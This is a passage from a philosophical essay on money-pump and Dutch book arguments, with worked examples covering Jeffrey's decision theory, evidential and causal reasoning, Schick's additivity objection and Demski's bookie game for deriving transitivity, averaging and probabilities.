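| B for A | 5 | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | accepts |
| C for B | 6 | 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 | accepts |
| A for C | 7 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | accepts |

The table leaves out fees already paid, since they reduce both options equally. The agent ends with A after paying 1.5, though it could have kept A for nothing.

The agent never had cyclic preferences. It first ranked the three objects equally. After the first offer it ranked B above the other two, after the second it ranked C above B and B above A, and after the third it ranked A above C and C above B. A single V represents its ranking at each stage. The preferences behind the three trades form a cycle, but the agent never held all three at once.

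If the agent had known all three offers were coming, it would have started with probabilities of 0.8 for A, 0.7 for C and 0.6 for B, and would have kept A.

Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, uses a similar case to explain what is wrong with some sure losses but not others. A diachronic Dutch book is a series of bets at different times that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent thinks a proposition is 60 per cent likely and pays $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it is true. Evidence then lowers the probability to 0.4, and the agent pays another $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is false. It has paid $1.20 and will get back exactly $1. But it has done nothing wrong, because the evidence could have gone the other way, and it would not have bought the second bet if it had. For Gallow, a diachronic Dutch book requires that a bookie who knows no more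 than the agent could adopt a strategy in advance that will lose the agent money in some cases and win it money in none.

The dealer had no such strategy if he knew only what the agent knew. Suppose that, before the third trade, the agent thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the dealer would offer A, and that an offer would raise the probability that A was good from 0.5 to 0.8. If the dealer didn't offer A, that probability would have to fall to 0.4, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The agent would then have ended with C, worth 7 minus fees of 1, and would have been glad to have given up A, which would have been worth only 4.

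### Knowing the tree

Gustafsson's requirement that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance has a precise effect in Jeffrey's theory. In a known tree, the agent is certain that if it accepts the first offer, the second will follow. The second offer therefore has probability 1 given the first acceptance, and for any X,

V(X given the first acceptance and the second offer) = V(X given the first acceptance).

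So the second offer gives the agent no new information, because the agent has already taken account of whatever the offers indicate about the objects. If the agent in the refusal example had known that the dealer would offer B, it would have given B a 0.4 probability of being genuine from the start and would never have preferred B to A.

An exploiter must therefore find an agent whose preferences are still cyclic once it knows what he is going to offer. Gustafsson ensures this by keeping the agent's preferences constant throughout each of his decision trees. But an agent might have cyclic preferences and lose them on hearing the offers. Rabinowicz and Eriksson discuss dispositions that disappear in this way, which philosophers call finkish. In an example they take from C. B. Martin, a wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but a circuit-breaker would open at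 the first touch. An agent with finkish cyclic preferences would be safe from every pump, because the preferences would disappear whenever someone tried to exploit them.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson doubt that it makes sense to credit people with dispositions to bet that regularly vanish when a bet is available. One could likewise deny that preferences which never survive an offer are real preferences. This reply is less convincing for Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent can rank snow above sun with no prospect of trading either. A pump doesn't show that such a ranking is irrational, so an opponent of finkish cycles would need another argument.

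The two papers on betting disagree about whether it matters that an offer can change an agent's belief. Bradley and Leitgeb see no difficulty if the agent then bets according to its new belief. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that someone who uses bets to measure a belief wants to find out what it was before the offer. They quote Frank Ramsey, who compared proposing a bet to introducing a charge into an electric field, which changes the field one is trying to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson's point seems more important for money pumps, because if the offers produced the preferences that led to the loss, the loss is not evidence against the preferences the agent had before.

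Gustafsson mentions Rachael Briggs's suggestion to let the exploiter know more than the agent, as long as he behaves as the agent expects. Her suggestion fits the examples rather well. The dealer with the possibly fake B knew more than the agent, but he did no harm because the agent expected him to favour fakes. The agent that traded in a circle paid its fees because it did not expect the offers.

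### Learning X and X being true

An agent that knows the decision tree must also know what it could learn as it moves through it. "B is genuine" and "I have learned that B is genuine" are different propositions, since B can be genuine without the agent learning it. Bradley gives the extreme case of someone who believes that she is isolated, and so can't receive any news without also learning that she was wrong to believe this.

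Gallow shows that an agent can lose money by confusing the two propositions. Suppose, using his numbers, that at least one of B and C is genuine, and the agent gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: only B is genuine, only C is, and both are. An honest expert will tell the agent that one of them is genuine, naming only one even if both are. The agent updates by conditionalization, the standard rule, which sets its new probabilities equal to its old probabilities given the evidence. If the expert names B, the agent rules out "only C", and its probability that both are genuine rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens if the expert names C, except that the agent rules out "only B".

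A bookie who knows this in advance can give the agent $1/3 for a ticket that pays $1 if both are genuine, then sell it back for $1/2 after the expert has spoken. The agent loses $1/6 whatever the expert says, and the bookie never needs to know more than the agent does.

The agent's mistake was to condition only on "B is genuine" when it had also learned that the expert chose to name B. Suppose the expert tosses a coin to decide which to name when both are genuine. He then names B with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and both are genuine in a third of those cases. The probability that both are genuine is therefore still 1/3 after he names B, so the agent has no reason to buy the ticket back at a higher price.

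Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield recommend conditioning in this way on the proposition that one has received exactly this evidence. Gallow thinks that people can't always do this, because they don't always know exactly what their evidence is. Someone who glances at a distant clock with no numerals learns that the hand is within a certain range, but may not be able to tell exactly what that range is. More generally, Gallow argues that the usual Dutch book argument for conditionalization assumes that the things an agent might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in every possible world. "B is genuine" and "C is genuine" do not form a partition, because both can be true.

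In Huttegger and Rothfus's decision trees, the propositions that an agent might learn at any point form a partition. An exploiter can usually meet this condition by using propositions that describe the offers themselves. "The dealer now offers only B", "he now offers only C" and "he now makes neither offer" form a partition if he never offers both at once, and the agent will normally know which is true. "B is good" and "C is good" do not form a partition, even when the offers are evidence for them.

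### What accepting reveals

An agent that knows the decision tree knows which offers it will face, but not whether it will accept them. Its acceptance of an offer may therefore be evidence of something else.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson imagine someone who is confident that she is not a gambler. A bookie offers her a bet on that proposition. If she accepts, she has some evidence that she is a gambler and so will lose.

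In a version with a trade, a woman has a vase worth 6 and knows that a dealer will offer her a clock worth 8 for it. The quality of both is certain. But she may have a compulsion to trade that will later ruin her finances, at a cost of 10, and people with the compulsion are more likely to accept such offers. She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she will accept. The probability that she has the compulsion is 0.5 given that she accepts and 0.1 given that she declines, so it is 0.2 overall.

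| How she gets the object | Clock | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| by lot, which reveals nothing about her | 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 | 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 4 |
| by accepting or declining the offer | 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 | 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 5 |

She would rather win the clock than the vase in a lottery, but under evidential decision theory she should keep the vase. Accepting the clock would only be a symptom of the compulsion, not a cause of it, so a causal decision theorist would use a probability of 0.2 for both options and make the trade. (Newcomb's problem, the best-known dispute between the two theories, has the same structure.) No amount of information about the dealer's plans would remove this obstacle, because the bad news comes from her own choice.

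Full descriptions of the end points can include the symptom. "I have the clock after accepting" has a desirability of 3, and "I have the vase after declining" has a desirability of 5. An exploiter needs the agent to have cyclic preferences over end points like these, and he can't infer those from her preferences over vases and clocks in general.

She may be able to remove the obstacle by introspection. Rabinowicz and Eriksson note that people often notice which way they are leaning before they decide. Suppose that the compulsion affects her choice only by producing an urge to trade, and that when she notices this urge, her probability of having the compulsion rises to 0.6. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about it, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6 whether she accepts or declines. Accepting has a desirability of 8 − 6 = 2 and declining has 6 − 6 = 0, so even an evidential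 decision theorist will take the clock. The obstacle remains only if she can't detect the urge, or if her choice gives her evidence about the compulsion that the urge did not.

Huttegger and Rothfus rely on a lemma that evidence from an agent's own choices also can't change its mind about how to continue. Once the agent has accepted the first offer, its desirability for each plan that begins with accepting is the old one minus V("I accept the first offer"). The same number is subtracted from each, so their order stays the same. Only new information from outside, such as the dealer's surprise offers, can reverse the order. The lemma doesn't apply to an agent with cyclic preferences, because it has no V.

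### Causal and evidential agents

An ordinary expected-utility agent that follows causal decision theory also faces most of these difficulties. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms, A at even odds and A with an 80 per cent chance of being good are different lotteries, so the agent that went round in a circle did not return to the lottery it began with. A causal decision theorist must also consider what accepting would bring about. Rabinowicz and Eriksson cite Hájek's example of someone who is fairly confident of falling asleep tonight but would lie awake trying if she had bet on it. Roughly, their rule is that a causal decision theorist should accept a bet on A only if its price, as a share of the prize, is no higher than the probability that A would be true if she made the bet, given that she has the opportunity to make it. The longer version of their paper, *The interference problem for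 the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, develops the same idea.

| What affects the trade | Must a causal decision theorist consider it? | Does knowing the tree remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| the offer is evidence about B | yes | yes |
| the prize depends on the facts, as in Forgery | yes | no |
| accepting would make B better or worse | yes | no |
| accepting is evidence of something it does not affect | no | no |

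Only the last effect is specific to evidential decision theory. In the vase example it prevents a trade that a causal decision theorist would recommend, but it can also protect an agent from a sure loss. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty on Monday. They wake her again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb discuss a series of bets Christopher Hitchcock devised against a Beauty who answers 1/2. On Sunday she makes an even bet of £15 on tails. Each time she wakes, a bookie who has taken the same drug offers her an even bet of £10 on heads.

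If she accepts every bet and the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. She is £5 worse off either way, and she could have worked this out on Sunday.

If Beauty is a causal decision theorist, she reasons on waking that her choice now doesn't affect what she does on any other day. She thinks the bet is equally likely to win or lose £10, so it seems fair. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she treats accepting now as a sign that she accepts whenever she wakes. The expected value of accepting is therefore 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £20 = −£5, so she declines and avoids the loss. Bradley and Leitgeb also argue that she should decline, though Rabinowicz and Eriksson cite work suggesting that this argument tacitly relies on evidential decision theory. A Beauty who answers 1/3 would decline on either theory.

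Someone designing a money pump can avoid this complication by choosing a situation in which accepting an offer is not a sign of anything the agent cares about. The agent must also believe this, because an agent that suspects its willingness to trade is a bad sign may turn down an offer it would otherwise take.

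## Charging a fee when money is also a proposition

In Jeffrey's theory, "I pay 1" is a proposition like any other, so an agent deciding whether to pay 1 for B has to evaluate "B and I pay 1". This is worth exactly 1 less than B only if paying gives the agent no evidence about the other things it cares about.

Suppose an heir does not yet know whether her family is rich. B is worth 8 to her, and being rich would add 4. She has noticed that people from rich families pay small charges without haggling, so she would take paying as a sign that she is rich. Her probability of being rich is 0.25 given B, and 0.75 given B and paying.

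| | Value if rich | Value if not rich | Probability of being rich | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 8 | 0.25 | 9 |
| B and I pay 1 | 11 | 7 | 0.75 | 10 |

V(B) also averages over the worlds where she has B and pays, but she thinks these are so unlikely that they barely affect the average. Paying costs her 1 whether or not she is rich, yet she ranks "B and I pay 1" above B. A causal decision theorist would tell her not to pay, since paying won't make her rich. But an exploiter who took her money could not use her ranking to show that she had lost anything.

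A smaller fee would not help him. What paying indicates about her wealth adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the desirability, so for a fee f,

V(B and I pay f) = 9 + 2 − f.

She loses by her own ranking only if the fee f is more than 2. If she now has A, worth 8, and follows evidential decision theory, she will trade as long as f is less than 3. An exploiter could therefore charge her 2.50 and she would trade at a loss, provided that paying 2.50 is no stronger a sign of wealth than paying 1.

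If paying is a bad sign, he may be unable to charge any fee. Suppose instead that she regards paying any fee as a sign of gullibility, and that this lowers the desirability by 3. Then V(B and I pay f) = 6 − f. She prefers B to A, but she would not pay even a penny to exchange A for B.

In both cases, B with the fee paid differs from B in more than the fee, so it is not a souring of B. Gustafsson has to assume that a suitable souring is always available, since otherwise an agent could escape every pump by preferring not to pay for anything. For an agent that cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as coins, he suggests charging a small chance of a fee. The exploiter then gets the money only some of the time but still risks nothing.

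Neither suggestion helps the exploiter find a souring among the heir's propositions, because agreeing to a small chance of paying may be just as good a sign of wealth. He could specify in the description that she is not rich. "B, I am not rich, and I pay 1" is worth 7, which is less than the 8 for "B and I am not rich". But Bolker's algebra is atomless, so every description leaves some facts unspecified, and paying might be evidence about those too. At some point he has to assume that the agent regards the payment as uninformative.

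### Money outside the algebra

*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* removes money from the algebra of propositions. Demski's agent chooses among prospects, each combining a proposition, an amount of money and a collection of contracts. A contract pays a stated sum if a stated proposition is true. Since the amount of money isn't a proposition, the agent has no probabilities conditional on it, and having B with 1 less is worse than having B.

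Demski's Lemma 1 lists eight conditions on these choices. Two of them require that the agent always choose at least one of the prospects on offer, and that it choose as it did before when no money or contracts are involved. Another requires that the agent prefer more money to less, other things being equal. The heir's ranking violated that requirement when her payment was a proposition.

Adding the same amount of money to every prospect on offer must also leave the agent's choice unchanged. If it chooses B over A when neither comes with money, it must choose B over A when each comes with £1,000. This lets the exploiter ignore the fees he has already collected.

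Actual people may not satisfy this condition. *Weird Things About Money* points out that a rational agent's utility may be logarithmic in money, so that each extra pound matters less than the one before. Suppose such an agent has £5 and values B at 0.1 more than A. Paying £1 for B would lower its utility by ln(5/4), about 0.22, so it declines. If we add £15 to both options, the same payment lowers its utility by ln(20/19), about 0.05, so it accepts. One could fix this by charging a percentage of the agent's wealth, which lowers a logarithmic agent's utility by the same amount however rich it is.

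If the agent strictly prefers B to A, there must also be an amount of money it would give up and still choose B, and a larger amount it would not give up for B. If the agent is willing to choose either of two prospects, charging any amount for one of them must make it unwilling to choose that one.

The remaining condition is that the value the agent places on a contract doesn't depend on its other contracts or on how much money it has. The value can still depend on which proposition the agent holds, as it should, because a contract that pays if A is true is worth more to an agent that already has A.

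### Infinite and infinitesimal amounts

Demski shows that these eight conditions don't rule out any ranking of propositions. No matter how an agent chooses among propositions, even if its preferences are cyclic, its choices can be extended to prospects in a way that satisfies all eight. If the conditions did rule out some rankings, anyone who used them in a money pump would be assuming part of what the pump is meant to prove.

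The proof in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* uses an unusual currency. Let ε be a positive amount smaller than every positive fraction of a pound. Then 1/ε is larger than any whole number of pounds. Sums of money can combine infinite, ordinary and infinitesimal parts, as in 3/ε + 5 + 2ε. (Strictly, one also needs ratios of such sums, because Demski requires a currency in which one can always divide.)

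The agent first compares the infinite parts of the sums and keeps only the prospects with the largest. It then applies its original choice function to the propositions in those prospects. If more than one prospect remains, it compares the ordinary and infinitesimal parts and keeps the largest. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would choose as follows.

| Options | What decides the choice | Choice |
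|---|---|---|
| A with £1,000,000 less, or B | the propositions, since neither sum has an infinite part | A with £1,000,000 less |
| A with 1/ε less, or B | the infinite parts | B |
| A with ε less, or A | the infinitesimal parts, since the propositions are the same | A |

The original choice function shows only which proposition the agent chooses, not how strongly the agent prefers it. The construction therefore needs some amounts of money that count for less than any preference and others that count for more. It uses ordinary sums for the first and infinite sums for the second. If the currency includes infinite sums and allows division, it also includes infinitesimal sums, since 1 divided by an infinite sum is infinitesimal.

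Demski notes that ordinary real-valued money would rule out some rankings. An agent might care first about how loyal it has been, measured by any real number from 0 to 1, and about comfort only to break ties. With such money, each combination of loyalty and comfort would have a price. At every degree of loyalty, there would be a gap between the prices of being comfortable and being uncomfortable. These gaps could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so such prices are impossible.

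The agent in the construction is not very sensible. It would pay a million pounds, or any other finite sum, to satisfy its slightest preference. Gustafsson calls it "fanatic" to pay any finite amount for a tiny increase in the chance of getting something one prefers infinitely, and the constructed agent treats all its preferences in much the same way. It also satisfies the condition that it value contracts independently only because it gives them no value at all. For example, it would accept a penny for a contract that is certain to pay £1.

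The lemma needs only one suitable extension to exist, so neither oddity undermines it. Demski does not claim that agents choose this way and thinks real-valued money would suit most of them better. But an existence result doesn't show that a particular agent's attitude to money satisfies the conditions, and an exploiter has to deal with the agent's actual attitude.

### When bets don't add up

Frederic Schick objected to both Dutch book and money pump arguments because the value of several things together need not be the sum of their separate values. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) illustrates the objection with someone who has $2 and needs to get home. The bus costs $1 and a cab costs $6. She would risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, and she would accept the same bet on five. But she wouldn't accept both bets together, because if she lost both she would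 have to walk.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the cab is worth 10 to her, the bus 5 and walking 0.

| Bets accepted | Chance of cab | Chance of bus | Chance of walking | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| one | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 5.83 |
| both | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 3.33 |

Either bet alone gains her 0.83, but the two together lose her 1.67. There is nothing irrational about this.

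Jeffrey's theory treats such cases as normal. For example, the employee hoping for a promotion and a transfer valued having both at more than the sum of the values of having each alone. Demski makes contracts an exception by assuming that the agent values them independently. His derivation of probabilities depends on this assumption. He defines the probability of a proposition as the value of a contract that pays 1 if the proposition is true. He then has to show that, for incompatible A and B, the probabilities of A and B add up to the probability of "A or B".

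Suppose an agent values a contract on A at 0.3 and a contract on B at 0.3, but the pair at only 0.5. A bookie gives the agent both contracts and then buys them back for 0.55. Next, he offers to sell the agent each contract for 0.29. If the agent buys both, it has the same contracts it started with and 0.03 less money.

Schick's agent would buy only one contract. Once it has the contract on A, the contract on B adds only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so it refuses to pay 0.29. It keeps the contract on A and 0.26 in cash, which are together worth 0.56 to it if the cash counts at face value, more than the 0.5 at which it values the pair of contracts. The bookie can be sure of his profit only if the agent values the second contract as if it did not have the first, which Demski assumes and Schick denies.

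Armendt defends additivity by changing the unit of payment. The woman who loses both bets loses $2 and has to walk home, so the dollars don't measure everything at stake. If bets paid out in quantities of value, the payoffs would already include the walk. She might reply that two losses together trouble her more than the sum of the two, however we measure them. Armendt answers that she should then also refuse to treat a bet with doubled stakes as twice the original bet. She would be rejecting the assumption that one set of odds can express her belief at any stakes, which anyone who uses bets to represent beliefs already makes.

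He admits that this answer does not cover people who value a combination at more than the sum of its parts, such as someone who pays more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones. Cyclic preferences raise a further difficulty. The natural unit of value in Jeffrey's theory is desirability, but an agent with cyclic preferences has no desirabilities, so an exploiter cannot pay it in that unit.

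Schick's objection is weaker against a pump that targets only cyclic preferences. That pump needs no contracts and only one fee, although the dean charged three. The exploiter can charge only for the trade that takes the agent back to where she began. Someone down to her last bus fare might pay that fee and refuse a second, but by then she could already have lost.

According to Armendt, the real fault is valuing one option in two ways, and the sure loss only dramatises it. An agent with cyclic preferences commits this fault if its fees add up. If it would pay 1 for each of three trades that take it from A back to A, it treats A as worth 3 more when it gets A by trading than when it keeps A. If the fees don't add up, this conclusion doesn't follow, and one has to argue from the single loss instead.

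### How much contrivance

In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski is uneasy about the assumptions he had to make, especially the long list about money. He worries about "how much contrivance we can throw into the setup" and wonders whether slightly different definitions would have led to a significantly different decision theory. He is also unhappy that one of his proofs requires agents to hold fractional and negative numbers of contracts.

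He describes money and contracts as "totally imaginary objects" that we add to the propositions the agent understands so that we can ask it hypothetical questions. On this view, the assumptions about them cannot be wrong, and the question is whether an agent should be moved by its answers. This is a fair reply to the objection that real money behaves differently. It does not help with Schick's agent, who can answer the hypothetical questions and then deny that the answers reveal anything wrong with its preferences.

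Demski chose imaginary objects to avoid assuming that the agent already believes in things like fair coins. But he concedes that an agent may find the hypotheticals convincing only to the extent that they resemble situations it believes in. Herrmann and colleagues' principle of austerity similarly excludes events the agent thinks impossible. Demski also suggests addressing the argument to an agent's designer, though he sees no clear reason why a designer should care about these scenarios in particular.

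His most promising suggestion is that coherence might be "contagious". If an agent cares about one thing roughly independently of everything else, and that thing behaves like money, it can serve as the currency in a money-pump argument for coherent preferences about everything else. This good can then be real, and the agent's algebra can include propositions about it.

The heir, for example, might agree to do an hour of dull work next Sunday, which she dislikes by 1, in exchange for B. If she thinks that rich and poor people are equally likely to agree to this, her probability of being rich stays at 0.25 and V(B and I do the work) = 8 + 1 − 1 = 8, so her ranking now reflects the loss. We can state the same requirement for an agent with no desirabilities. A pump that ends by returning the agent to A requires the agent to prefer A without the work to A with the work, and A with the work to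 B.

Approximate independence may be enough, depending on how strong the agent's preferences are. A change of one percentage point in the heir's probability of being rich changes desirability by 0.04. If agreeing to the work lowers that probability by one point, she will not agree to any work for a trade that improves her position by less than 0.04. If agreeing raises the probability by one point, the exploiter must ask for work she dislikes by more than 0.04 to leave her worse off by her own ranking.

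## A trading game that yields transitivity and averaging

Demski added money and contracts to propositions to set up a game between an agent and a bookie. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, he asks what an agent's preferences must be like if no bookie can exploit it. His answer is close to Jeffrey's theory. The preferences must be transitive, satisfy averaging, and be representable by probabilities and desirabilities. Demski thought someone might already have proved this, but he could not find a proof. The closest result he knew was Stuart Armstrong's in *Money pumping*, which concerns lotteries.

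### Offers and tests

A diplomat may work in Lima, in Oslo, or at home next year. At every point in the game she holds one of Demski's prospects. For example, it might combine "I work in Lima or Oslo", no money, and a contract that pays 1 if she works in Lima. The bookie chooses her starting prospect.

The bookie can then offer her sets of prospects, one set at a time. Each set must include the prospect she holds, and she chooses one from it. If she is willing to choose any of several, the bookie picks among them. Demski does not let her pick at random because he would not want to call an agent safe if it sometimes escaped exploitation only by luck.

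After making all his offers, the bookie can test propositions. Suppose he tests "I work in Lima". If it is true, the diplomat then holds "I work in Lima" and her contract pays 1. If it is false, she holds "I work in Oslo" and her contract is worthless. A test cannot contradict what the agent already holds, so if the diplomat had held "I work in Oslo" before the test, that proposition could only have tested true. The bookie may end the game at any time. Demski puts all the offers before all the tests to keep the game simple, and doubts that this makes any other difference.

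### When the agent regrets its trades

Demski decides whether the bookie has exploited the agent by comparing what the agent ends up with to what it would have had if it had kept its starting prospect. He makes the comparison differently if the agent has changed propositions.

If the agent enters the tests with the same proposition it started with, it has exchanged only money and contracts, and the tests would have had the same results without the trades. Demski therefore puts the starting prospect through the same tests with the same results. Suppose the diplomat pays 10 for a contract that pays 1 if she works in Oslo. Compared with refusing, she has 9 less if the test shows that she will work in Oslo and 10 less if it shows that she won't, so she regrets the purchase either way.

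Suppose she starts with "I work in Lima or Oslo" and pays 1 to exchange it for "I work in Oslo". After the trade, a test of whether she works in Oslo can only come out true. But we can't say she would have worked in Oslo without paying, because the test may have come out true only because of the trade. If we counted this as a loss, anyone who ever paid to make something true would be irrational.

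When the agent has changed propositions, Demski therefore considers every result the tests could have had if the agent had kept its starting prospect. The agent regrets its trades only if what it now has is not better than any of these results. If Lima is worth 4 to the diplomat and Oslo 6, then Oslo with 1 less is worth 5. This is better than Lima, which she might have got by refusing, so she does not regret the trade.

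A strategy for the bookie is a generalized Dutch book if the agent regrets its trades however the tests turn out, and is strictly worse off in at least one case.

### Transitivity

Demski lets the agent choose from sets of any size, so he first shows that these choices must agree with its preferences between pairs. Suppose the agent would choose A from A, B and C, even though it prefers B to A. It starts with B, and when the bookie offers it all three, it takes A. The bookie then offers to swap A for B for a small fee. The agent pays, and now has B again but less money than it started with.

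Transitivity requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. If the agent has the first two preferences but strictly prefers A to C, the bookie exploits it in three trades.

| Round | What the bookie offers | What the agent then holds |
|---|---|---|
| start | | A |
| 1 | keep A, or take B | B |
| 2 | keep B, or take C | C |
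| 3 | keep C, or take A for a fee | A, minus the fee |

The assumptions about money guarantee that some fee is small enough for the agent to accept the last trade. The agent then has the proposition it started with and less money, so the bookie does not need to test anything.

The argument also works if the agent is indifferent between A and B, or between B and C, because the bookie picks whenever the agent is willing to choose either. An agent that always kept what it had in such cases would still not be safe. In *Money pumping*, the bookie adds a tiny trinket to each such offer and gets the trinkets back later.

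Demski also assumes that the agent can get A back by trading for it, so the proof applies only if the agent doesn't care how it got A, or if caring about that would be irrational.

### Averaging

The diplomat values Lima at 4 and Oslo at 6. The averaging axiom requires her to value "Lima or Oslo" at an amount from 4 to 6. If she values it at 7 or 3, no desirabilities can represent her ranking, but she can still value each proposition at these amounts of money. Demski shows that a bookie can exploit her in both cases.

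| | "Lima or Oslo" valued at 7 | "Lima or Oslo" valued at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| She starts with | Oslo, valued at 6 | Lima or Oslo, valued at 3 |
| She pays 0.5 and takes | Lima or Oslo, valued at 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 | Lima, valued at 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| The bookie tests for Lima, and she has | Lima minus 0.5 (3.5) or Oslo minus 0.5 (5.5) | Lima minus 0.5 (3.5) |
| If she had refused, she would have | Oslo (6) | Lima (4) or Oslo (6) |

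If she values "Lima or Oslo" at 7, she gives up Oslo for it and then finds out which city she will get. Either result is worse than the Oslo she started with. If she values it at 3, she pays for Lima, but if she had refused, she would have got either Lima for free or Oslo, which she prefers.

The bookie has to choose the right city to trade. If the diplomat values "Lima or Oslo" at 7 and starts with Lima, she might end up with Oslo minus 0.5, which is better than Lima. To exploit her from that starting point, he would have to charge more than 2, so that even Oslo minus the fee was worth less than 4, and she would pay up to 3. Similarly, if she values "Lima or Oslo" at 3, selling Oslo to her works only for a fee between 2 and 3. Demski's choices let the bookie succeed with any fee she would accept.

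Someone might value "Lima or Oslo" at 7 because she enjoys suspense, or at 3 because she hates not knowing. The first person could complain that the bookie's test spoiled the suspense she had paid for. The second could say that she paid to end her uncertainty, and that the bookie never told her he was about to end it for free. Both complaints are reasonable, but people can care about suspense without violating averaging. Suspense is part of how things might go, so in Jeffrey's theory it belongs in the propositions. Someone who enjoys suspense can rank "I work in Lima and find out in March" above "I work in Lima and find out today", and do the same for Oslo. Her desirability for "Lima or Oslo" is an average over these possibilities, so it still lies between the desirabilities of the two cities.

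An agent violates averaging only if it ranks "Lima or Oslo" above both cities or below both after accounting for all such considerations. This attitude is much stranger, since the diplomat will work in one of the two cities whether or not anyone tests which.

To exploit an agent that values "Lima or Oslo" at 7, the bookie must also be able to exchange Oslo for "Lima or Oslo", which reopens a question the agent had already settled. The diplomat could return a signed contract for Oslo and accept a sealed envelope that contains a contract for one of the two cities. But owning the envelope is a further proposition, and she might value it at 7 because the envelope is beautifully made. As with the tickets for snow and sun, the exploitation works only if she ranks the envelope as she ranks the proposition it stands for.

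### From bets to probabilities

Demski's probabilities are the values the agent places on contracts that pay 1, so he has to show that these values obey the laws of probability.

Suppose an agent values the contract on Lima at −0.1. The contract can only bring in money, but the agent would pay 0.05 to get rid of it. It would then be 0.05 worse off if it did not go to Lima and 1.05 worse off if it did. So no probability can be negative. If the agent values a contract on the tautology at 0.9, it will sell it for 0.95 and give up a certain payment of 1. If it values the contract at 1.1, it will pay 1.05 for the same certain payment. So the tautology must have a probability of exactly 1.

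The probability that one of two incompatible propositions is true must also equal the sum of their probabilities. Demski's proof uses the strategy that Schick's agent resists, in which a bookie buys back two contracts as a pair and sells them again one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the standard argument, in which the bookie also bets on "Lima or Oslo". If the agent gives "Lima or Oslo" a lower probability than the sum for the two cities, the bookie sells the agent a bet on each city and buys a bet on "Lima or Oslo" from the agent. The payouts cancel, and the agent loses the difference in price.

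Demski also requires the agent to give every proposition except the contradiction a probability greater than 0, which most versions of probability theory do not require. If the agent gave Lima a probability of 0, it would be willing to give away a contract on Lima. It would then lose 1 if it went to Lima and nothing otherwise. This counts as exploitation under Demski's definition because the agent never gains from the trade and sometimes loses.

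Because of this law, real numbers are not always enough. Suppose a dart will hit exactly one point on a line, and the agent's algebra includes a proposition for each point. At most one point can have a probability above 1/2, at most nine can have a probability above 1/10, and so on. So if all the probabilities were real numbers, we could list every point with a positive probability. But no list contains all the points on a line, so some points must have infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive fraction.

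### The expected-utility formula

Averaging says only that the value of "Lima or Oslo" lies between the values of the two cities. Demski also needs a formula for exactly where it lies. For incompatible A and B, he claims that an agent no bookie can exploit must satisfy

V(A or B)·P(A or B) = V(A)·P(A) + V(B)·P(B).

Dividing both sides by P(A or B) gives Jeffrey's formula. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states it for any proposition and any partition of states. An act's utility is then the average of the utilities of the act combined with each state, weighted by the probability of that state given the act. So an act doesn't need an expected utility separate from its utility.

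Suppose the diplomat gives each city a probability of 0.2. The formula then puts the value of "Lima or Oslo" at 5. If she values it at 4.5, she satisfies averaging but violates the formula.

Demski tries to exploit such an agent with contracts alone. Ignoring some tiny adjustments, the bookie starts the diplomat with contracts that cost her 4 if she works in Lima and 6 if she works in Oslo. He offers to replace them with a contract that costs her 4.5 if she works in either city. At her probabilities, the old contracts are worth −2 and the new one is worth −1.8, so she will pay 0.1 to switch. Demski concludes that she is worse off whatever the tests show. But if she works in Oslo, she is better off, because she has paid 4.6 instead of 6, so his proof fails as he wrote it. No fee could fix it, because the switch is a good bet at her own probabilities.

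The formula itself can still be defended, because the bookie can exploit her by combining a bet with a change of proposition. He starts her with "Lima or Oslo" and contracts that pay her 1 if she works in Lima and cost her 1 if she works in Oslo. Given that she will work in one of the two cities, she regards them as equally likely, so the contracts are worth 0 to her and she values the package at 4.5. He then offers her Lima with 0.6 in cash, which she values at 4.6, and she accepts. If she had refused, she would have had either Lima plus 1 or Oslo minus 1. Both are worth 5 to her, so she regrets the trade.

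If she instead valued "Lima or Oslo" at 5.5, the bookie could start her with Oslo and a debt of 1, worth 5 in total. He would offer "Lima or Oslo" with the same contracts for a fee of 0.4. She would value this at 5.1 and accept, but would end up with something worth 4.6 whichever city she got.

For this to yield Demski's formula, the odds she uses while holding "Lima or Oslo" must also match her original probabilities. Suppose that while holding it she would value a contract on Lima at 0.7 instead of 0.5. The bookie starts her with the tautology and two contracts, one that pays her 1 if she works in Lima and one that costs her 0.6 if she works in either city. She values the contracts together at 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04 and pays 0.02 to get rid of them. He then tests "Lima or Oslo". If it is true, the contracts would have been worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 to her, and if it is false, she would have owed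 nothing, so she regrets paying in both cases.

### Agents that no bookie can exploit

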